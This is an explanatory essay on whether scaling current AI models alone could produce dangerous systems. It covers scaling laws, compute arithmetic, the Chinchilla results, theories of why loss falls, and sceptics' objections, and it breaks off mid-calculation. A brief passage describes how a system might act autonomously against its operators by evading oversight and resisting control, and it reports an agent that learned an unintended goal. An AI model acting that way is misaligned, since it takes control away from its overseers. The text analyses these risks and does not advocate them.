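# Whether scaling up current AI models is enough to produce dangerous systems

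## The argument and the background needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the resulting model does a task well, instead of programmers writing out the rules for the task. Since about 2010, developers have trained models with increasing numbers of parameters, amounts of data and computing power. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) describes how, over the same period, AI systems went from struggling to count to solving complex mathematics problems and writing software.

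One argument about AI risk starts from this history. According to this argument, models are growing exponentially, and their growth, rather than new programming, drives what they can do, so few further advances in code are needed to get from current models to dangerous ones. If that is right, anyone with enough money and chips can build dangerous systems by using known methods to make larger models; otherwise, somebody still has to invent something.

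The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* makes a strong version of the argument. The group expected developers to scale up by another factor of 10,000 after GPT-4, to a model 100 million times the size of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. It thought such a model should imitate top machine-learning researchers well enough to speed up its own further development. This argument does not rely on any new idea besides scaling. Most versions of the argument are milder. The introductory site AISafety.info describes progress as largely driven by the rapid scaling of resources, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI models, includes the line "The story is dominated by scale."

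Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Models are growing exponentially.
2. Growth, more than new programming, drives what models can do.
3. Growth will continue for long enough.
4. Dangerous capabilities lie within the range that growth will reach.

The conclusion is that few further coding advances are needed before dangerous systems appear. A coding advance is a new idea in the learning algorithm, the training recipe or the software around a model. Running an existing recipe with more resources does not count.

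### What each premise needs

The premise that models are growing is largely a matter of historical record. By Epoch AI's count, the computing used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. But "growing" can refer to parameters, training data or training compute (the total arithmetic of a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). These quantities together make up scale, and they usually rise together, but not always. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter critical of AI hype, pointed to strong pressure in the industry towards smaller models. Testing the premise therefore requires records of past models that cover each quantity separately.

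Premise 2 is a causal claim, so no growth curve can establish it. A commenter on AISafety.info's introduction objected that evidence of rising inputs is not evidence of rising capabilities. The reply was that this is why the success of scaling came as a surprise. That is a fair reply, but compute, data and algorithms all improved in the same years, so a chart of capability against time can't show how much each contributed. Controlled experiments can separate their effects by holding the algorithm fixed while varying the scale, or the other way round. Statistical studies try to do the same using data on released models. Some recent evidence also counts against the simplest version of the premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing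 when models are used, rather than from model size alone.

Whether growth lasts long enough depends on money, chips, electricity and data. The same assessment estimates that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation, which investors will pay only while they expect a return. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a race between AI's contribution to further progress and the research effort and spending that each further step requires, both of which grow exponentially. The difference between their growth rates determines the long-run outcome, but it is hard to measure early on.

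People leave premise 4 unstated more often than any other. It concerns how far current models would have to improve to become dangerous, which the rate of growth alone doesn't show. Relevant evidence includes tests of dangerous capabilities in current models, studies of AI doing AI research, theoretical arguments about what scaling can reach, and the judgement of researchers.

### How the conclusion can fail while growth is real

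Even if models keep growing, and growth has driven most of the progress so far, it doesn't follow that scaling alone will produce dangerous systems. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes this objection by comparing scaling to building a tower, which can go higher and higher but will never get to the moon, because that takes a rocket. Carlini used to think this was true of neural networks but no longer does. Physical laws explain why a tower can't reach the moon, and a sceptic about scaling needs a comparable reason why progress from scaling should stop before systems become dangerous.

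*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* raises a possible objection based on the training task, which for language models is predicting the next word. When the essay was written, models had matched human accuracy at this task but not human performance at answering questions. So the argument for scaling needs an extra assumption, for instance that prediction can teach models enough to give them the other abilities too.

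The argument would also fail if dangerous systems needed far more compute than is within reach. In *Will scaling work*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, in which the sceptic infers from scaling curves that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The remaining billionfold increase would take about thirteen years if compute kept growing fivefold a year. The sceptic's estimate now looks too high, since the same report describes systems that had already discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. But the sceptic's reasoning is sound, because premises 1 and 2 could both be true however much compute a dangerous system needed.

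The most careful version of a related argument is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). DeepMind claims that increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until about 2030, and that further increases will keep producing gains. It says the forecast could fail if the current approach stalls before it reaches capabilities for severe harm, or if a different approach replaces it. Because algorithmic efficiency is one of the three inputs, DeepMind is defending growth and new algorithms together, and its claims alone give no reason to think that few coding advances remain. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also considers scaling together with other technical work. It records substantial disagreement over whether scaling, along with refining and combining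 existing techniques, can produce broadly human-level AI, but refining and combining those techniques could involve a good deal of programming.

### How a model is made

The core program behind a language model is short. It defines layers of simple arithmetic units, the connections between them, and a rule for adjusting the strength of each connection. These strengths are called parameters. Most current models use the transformer layout, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. Much the same code can define a small model or one a thousand times larger. Almost all of a model's abilities come from the parameter values it learns in training, which is why premise 2 is plausible.

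In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect and clean text, split it into tokens (three English words make about four), and have the model predict each next token. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how far the loss falls as scale rises.

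Post-training then turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. These automatic checks are the basis of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work at length before it answers.

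Using the finished model also takes computing power. A reasoning model often does better when it works longer on a problem, even though its parameters don't change. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent and carry out a task over many steps.

### Counting the arithmetic

A rule of thumb connects the components of scale:

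**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the six operations per parameter per token by counting them. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Learning also needs a backward pass, which uses two operations per parameter to compute how the loss depends on that parameter, and two more to compute how the loss depends on each layer's inputs, so that earlier layers can adjust too.

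For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained on the same compute budget as an older model, Gopher. They give Gopher's budget as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an eighth too low, so the rule is only a rule of thumb. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Measured in parameters, the model had shrunk, and measured in compute, it had not changed, but it performed better because its makers had found a better way to divide the budget between parameters and data.

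Regulators' examples also show that a model's size alone doesn't determine its training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the European Commission's worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, as the rule predicts. Another model, with only 1 billion parameters, used almost nine times as much compute.

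The rule needs adjusting in two common cases. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so only those parameters count. Very long texts add work for the attention mechanism. In a model about 8,000 units wide, this extra work equals the rest of the model's work at around 64,000 tokens.

Using a model skips the backward pass, so the compute needed drops to two operations per parameter per token. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on one answer. About 420 million such answers would use as much compute as the whole training run. Developers can make the answers ten times longer, using ten times the compute, without changing the parameter count or the training compute.

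### What counts as a coding advance

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from the word "coding". People use it for at least four different sorts of work.

The narrowest is a new learning algorithm. The standard example is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to transformers. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists only six landmark discoveries that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024.

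Developers also improve models with better training data and tasks. They filter text, generate synthetic examples, build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation). Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, argues that most of the measured fall in the compute needed for a given capability may come from such improvements. These gains don't require a new learning algorithm, but a developer who only adds chips and keeps the same data and tasks won't get them.

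The third sort of work is building software around the model. *Position* (2026) accepts that scaling is effective but argues that agent systems deserve more attention than ever-larger single models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support for this view. It finds that notable AI contributions to science often depend less on the raw power of the latest model than on how developers integrate it into a system.

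Engineers can also get more compute by keeping more chips busy. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and they typically deliver 30–50% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database. Raising a cluster from 30% to 50% of peak gives two-thirds more compute from the same hardware. Keeping chips busy gets harder as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time and a three-month limit on training, runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could not use their hardware efficiently.

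The argument looks strongest if only new learning algorithms count as coding advances, since few of them have been landmarks. If data and training tasks also count, premise 2 is in doubt, because a large share of the gains may come from programming. If the software around models counts, coding advances happen all the time, and "few" becomes hard to defend. If the engineering counts, the contrast the argument relies on disappears, because exponential growth is then itself a product of coding advances and premise 3 requires more of them.

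Even with a strict definition, it can be hard to divide credit between new ideas and scale. Epoch AI describes scale-dependent advances, which save more compute the more compute a developer uses. Such an idea may help little in a small model and a great deal in a large one. The gain in the large model comes partly from the idea and partly from the added scale, and there is no obviously correct way to split it.

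The number of advances still needed also doesn't determine how soon they will come. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law to argue that even if one more is needed, it may not be far off. Under this rule of thumb, a wait that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting *T* more and a one-in-four chance of ending within *T*/3. Nine years after the transformer, that gives a 25% chance of a comparable discovery within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within about five. The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing else about the field, so these numbers deserve little weight, but they do weaken the case for treating "it needs a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying.

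### What makes a system dangerous

Premise 4 also depends on what "dangerous" means. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines severe harm as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. This includes the permanent destruction of humanity but not a self-driving car crash, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. DeepMind leaves society to draw the line between the two. A dangerous system is therefore one that could cause or enable severe harm, and it might do so by three routes.

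One danger is misuse by people. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if it never acts without being asked. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models had this ability.

Another is that a system acts autonomously against its operators' wishes. This takes a wider set of abilities, including evading oversight, carrying out long plans and withstanding attempts to regain control.

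The remaining route to harm is indirect, through the automation of AI research. If AI systems help to build better ones, progress speeds up, and new capabilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. DeepMind expects AI to do the same sort of research that people do, rather than, say, a model editing its own parameters. A system that can do AI research could make the missing coding advances itself, so dangerous systems might be close even if many advances remain.

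The routes call for different capabilities, so there is no single distance to danger, and growth could reach one of them years before another.

Having a capability is also different from being disposed to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but it had learned to pursue something other than what its trainers wanted. The report lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity. With misuse, a person supplies the intent, and the model's disposition matters mainly for whether it refuses.

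For a capability to cause harm, someone must still grow the pathogen in a laboratory, or an operator must give the agent permission to run code on critical systems. The growth argument concerns only capability. All four premises could be true of a model that never hurts anyone, because it refuses harmful requests or its operators keep it away from such systems.

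## Theoretical reasons to expect scale to suffice, or to fall short

Several years before language models became useful, a few researchers were arguing that known methods might be enough. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, used the name "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a better than 10% chance that people would build one, partly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of thought. But he expected developers to work out many details of how to design and train powerful models, so prosaic AGI could still take a lot of programming.

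Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. In 1997, for example, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game.

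Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports only part of the argument for scaling up current models, though people often cite it for that purpose. Researchers had to invent the search and learning methods whose success it describes. Sutton calls for general methods that can discover things for themselves, but he doesn't claim that researchers already have all the methods they need.

The boldest early statement of the view that scale could suffice is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and was trained only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern concluded that intelligence might be just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

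Gwern's argument starts from the task of predicting text. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. People manage about 0.7 bits, and to match them a model would have to handle cause and effect, remember which people in a story are dead, and follow an argument to its conclusion. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made much the same argument in 2023, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

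A model with a low enough loss might have to be intelligent, but the argument's weak point, as Gwern recognised, is that training might never get that far. There might not be enough text, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern concluded from GPT-3's results that these worries were mistaken, but the theory hadn't predicted those results. Gwern calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would cut GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, and admitted to having no idea what abilities that would bring.

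### The weak and strong versions

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that often go under one name. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law when training compute grows, which means that each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same proportion. According to the strong hypothesis, new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. Gwern's strong version goes further, to ever more sophisticated behaviour and eventually general intelligence. (Gwern also uses "weak" differently, for the view that researchers must invent the parts of a brain-like system one by one and then scale each of them.)

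Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak version of the hypothesis can be tested. It predicts that loss will follow the curve, so it would be false if loss flattened out. But they find this version uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only as an indicator of abilities. The strong version doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so if one fails to appear, its defenders can always say that the next, larger model will have it.

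The choice of score can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. If a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit the figure is about 60%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Accuracy per digit has grown steadily, but a test that marks only whole answers shows a leap. For dangerous capabilities the whole answer may well be what matters, since an attack program with one wrong step usually fails. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a real jump in what an attacker can do.

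They object that the claim is too vague to test, which does not make it false. A hypothesis that specified an ability and the amount of compute at which it should appear would be strong and could be proved wrong. Premise 4 of the growth argument depends on a forecast of that kind, and a theory of why loss falls might provide one.

### Why error falls as a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction breaks down into a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Training teaches the most often used ones first, and a larger model gets further down the list. Suppose that the *k*th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α). After a model has learned the first *n*, the remaining loss comes from all those it still lacks, and their shares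 add up to:

**remaining loss ∝ n^−α**

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the model's parameter count, and loss falls as a power law in that count with exponent α. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(1+α), because to learn a quantum, a model needs some minimum number of training examples that use it, and some quanta are rarely used.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues made a toy task out of 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether a particular three bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while their average error fell smoothly. In Pythia, a family of open language models, some tokens became predictable suddenly at a certain model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. That fits the theory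 only if most predictions depend on many quanta at once, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into clusters by skill. Cluster sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory required −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps.

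If the theory is roughly right, a model will suddenly become able to do a task that depends on one quantum, but will improve gradually at a task that draws on many quanta spread along the list. Measuring how often a skill helps to predict the training text would make it possible to forecast when a model would learn it, since a skill ten times rarer would need ten times as much text. Rereading the same text doesn't help because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, repeated passes create no new rare skills. By the same logic, a model of any size trained by pretraining alone would be very late to learn, or would never learn, the skills that hardly any text uses. Those could include some of the practical know-how needed to make a weapon.

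Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, start from geometry instead. They treat each input as a point on a surface with *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A trained model fits the points it has seen and fills in the gaps between them. With *D* training points, the distance from a new point to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. Loss depends on a power of that distance, typically the fourth, which gives:

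**loss ∝ D^(−4/d)**

With four dimensions, doubling the data halves the loss, but with forty, the exponent is only 0.1 and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as much data. The rule held well in artificial tasks where Bahri and colleagues had set the number of dimensions themselves, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

On this account, more scale gives a finer fit, with no distinct point at which a new ability appears. The derivation also assumes that new points come from the same surface as the training data, so it gives no reason to expect good answers to questions unlike anything in the data. It doesn't rule out such answers, because the surface is formed by the model's own internal representation, where two problems that look different to a person may lie close together.

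Both theories trace the power law to structure in the data, but newer work disputes that it has to come from there. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. The data contained no power laws, and the only thing to learn was which points were connected, yet the loss still fell as a power law. This should make people more careful with smooth scaling curves, since a model that learns only a table of connections can produce one.

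Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, support the older view. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps prediction. From these two measurements alone, they predicted how fast loss would fall with more data, and the prediction matched the results of small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a possible reconciliation in which how fast loss falls may depend on language statistics early in training and on general features of the models' design later.

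Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are fixed for current language models, which bears directly on premise 2. On their account, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. Better architectures, optimisers and data would then lower the curve without making it steeper. Lowering the curve by 10% would still be worth nearly a doubling of compute, which weakens the support that fixed exponents seem to give to the view that scale matters more than programming. An idea that changed the exponent would be a scale-dependent advance, worth more with every increase in compute, and Liu and Gore mention preliminary evidence that other exponents are possible. They present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

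### What scale may not supply

Most sceptics don't deny that loss will keep falling, but they think current models lack something that more of the same training won't provide. They disagree about what that is.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the inference from lower loss to greater ability. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that the measures that improve with scale don't capture genuine comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding. A milder early sceptic wrote, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, that most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models. The sceptic thought that making models larger mainly removed noise from abilities they already had, and expected future models to be highly impactful but banal.

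Marcus is right that loss and ability are different things. In Gwern's pronoun example, an error that any reader would notice hardly affects the average loss. But the example also weakens Marcus's case, because it means a tiny fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. The prediction of banality describes today's models poorly. However, it was about making models larger, and developers have since added reasoning training and other methods, so the models' success doesn't prove it wrong about scale alone.

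Another objection is that a model stops learning when its training ends. Sutton, whose essay did much to strengthen the case for scale, raised this in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He suggested that they might become another example of the bitter lesson, once systems that learn from their own experience overtake systems that depend on human text. Models do adapt within a conversation, as GPT-3 did when it learned tasks from examples, and agent software can store notes for later, but neither changes the model's parameters. Storing notes may make up for this in a task like breaking into a computer network over a weekend, but perhaps not in running an organisation for years.

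Sutskever has also moved away from the view that scale is enough. In November 2025, by then running his own company, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people, who need far fewer examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles as a test of reasoning, had drawn on the same contrast in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, skill gained from unlimited data does not prove intelligence.

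If Chollet is right, scale could make models more skilled without making them much more intelligent. That matters less for danger than for the definition of intelligence, because a model that needed trillions of tokens to learn hacking can still hack. Inefficient learning does protect people where examples are scarce and hard to produce. Laboratory work with living organisms is one such area, because each trial takes days and much of the skill is never written down.

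Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text is the wrong material. He left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up, AMI, and regards large language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, sets out the sum behind his position. A large language model trains on 20–30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes and is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second passing through the optic nerves:

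16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

A small child has taken in as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI, because a system must also understand the physical world.

The calculation shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it doesn't justify the word "never". Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision is much like the next, whereas people have already selected and condensed what they write down. The calculation is also in tension with the complaint that models need far more data than people. If a child's visual experience counts, a person has had an enormous amount of training by the time they learn anything difficult. A teenager learning to drive, for example, has already spent some seventeen years watching things move, which complicates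 LeCun's frequent point that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

Scaling may also fall short because it doesn't give models goals. In the same 2025 interview, Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said that predicting the next token isn't one, because it doesn't change anything in the world. This objection applies to pretraining, but reasoning training rewards a model for solving a problem, and an agent program gives it something to achieve. Both are coding advances in the sense used here, so Sutton's point weakens the claim that scale alone is enough, even if developers have partly dealt with the problem.

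Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which is mainly about past efficiency gains, Byrnes writes that this AI wouldn't depend on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to reach general intelligence. If so, the argument that scaling up current models leads to danger is wrong, but a single new idea could still produce dangerous systems on existing hardware. Byrnes expects the change to be sudden.

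### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Some sceptical claims are easier to test than the strong scaling hypothesis, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim that something can't be done. In a paper that the IT之家 report presents alongside LeCun's view, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't replace human genius because they lack the creative leap. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because nobody has written down the answers for a model to copy, and a computer can often check the result.

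On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November five outside experts accepted that proof, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed.

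These results show that AI systems can do more than recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do. They also count against reading the geometric theory as a limit on originality, because if the models are filling gaps between known points, those gaps are wide enough to contain some of the most famous open problems.

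LeCun's position holds up better because he never based it on mathematics, and a proof doesn't show whether a robot can clear a table. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but fall short in the physical world, where most things are not.

OpenAI's mathematical proofs are strong evidence of what current AI can do, but they only weakly support the view that scale, rather than new methods, made it possible. The public information is mostly about how OpenAI used its model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts released on 6 October contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. Those figures don't reveal the model's size,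 its training compute, how much reasoning training it had, or whether its makers used a new method, and OpenAI has not released the model for others to examine. Mathematics also suits reasoning training unusually well, since software can check many answers.

### Danger without general intelligence

Nearly all the sceptical arguments are about human-level or general intelligence, whereas the growth argument is about dangerous systems. A system can fall well short of general intelligence and still help someone cause severe harm.

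LeCun conceded in Seoul that language models excel at programming, which is the main skill behind hacking and a large part of AI research. A model with no grasp of physical objects could still be dangerous in both areas. His objection about physical understanding carries more weight for biological weapons, which require delicate work with real materials, but a person can do that work with the model's advice.

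The other missing ingredients also matter for some dangers and not for others. A model that forgets everything between sessions would have trouble escaping its operators and staying free for months, but it could still answer a malicious user's questions within a single session. A model doesn't need goals of its own to be misused. Poor generalisation might stop a model from inventing a new kind of attack, but many damaging attacks use known methods against unpatched systems. To show that scale won't produce dangerous systems, a sceptic would have to name the harm and explain which missing ingredient prevents it.

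## Experiments that vary the scale of training

Researchers can test directly whether scale makes a model better. They train a series of models with the same design on the same sort of text, varying only the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute, and fit a curve to the results. If nothing else differs between the models, scale must have caused any improvement. Developers can also use the curve to estimate how well a larger model will do before paying to train it.

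### How to spend a larger budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this design on transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each component of scale, as long as the others weren't limiting performance. The exponents were small: 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by only about 5%.

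The shape of the model mattered even less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by a few per cent. This is good evidence for premise 2, because the same experiments also varied scale, which had a much larger effect. But changing a transformer's proportions is a modest design change, so we can infer little from the result about what a new idea could do.

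Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The advice was influential. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different recommendation from Kaplan and colleagues. In one of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. A model that is too small can't learn enough from the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. For each budget, the loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, and the best size is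 the one with the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. With ten times the compute, parameters and data should therefore each grow about threefold. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice at full scale by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, but they could afford only that one comparison.

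They blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule to lower it in every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time:

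| Change to the experiment | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate on a separate timetable for each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 themselves, and a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.) The last step worked with a learning rate that never decreased after the warm-up, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was mostly wrong, although their advice was right.

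Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the model can use. These make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters and almost none of a very large one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law over the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They also left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

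All these faults affect small models much more than large ones, so they distorted the lower end of the curve. Developers extrapolated from that curve to larger models, and for about two years they built models that were too large for their data.

A newer study, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the same problem can be avoided, but only with a more extensive search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The results depended most on how many combinations of settings they tried per model size. With 4 they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. The law became visible at 64 and accurate at 256. How they counted parameters made little difference, which seems to conflict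 with Pearce and Song's account, though Lourie and colleagues were studying whether a usable curve appears, not why one exponent came out too high.

They also found that larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This slightly supports the growth argument. Describing scaling as "the same recipe with more resources" would be misleading if each increase in size needed more delicate engineering than the last, but over this range tuning became easier.

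### A formula for loss

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because many sentences could continue in several ways and no model can predict them perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on finite data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

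The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

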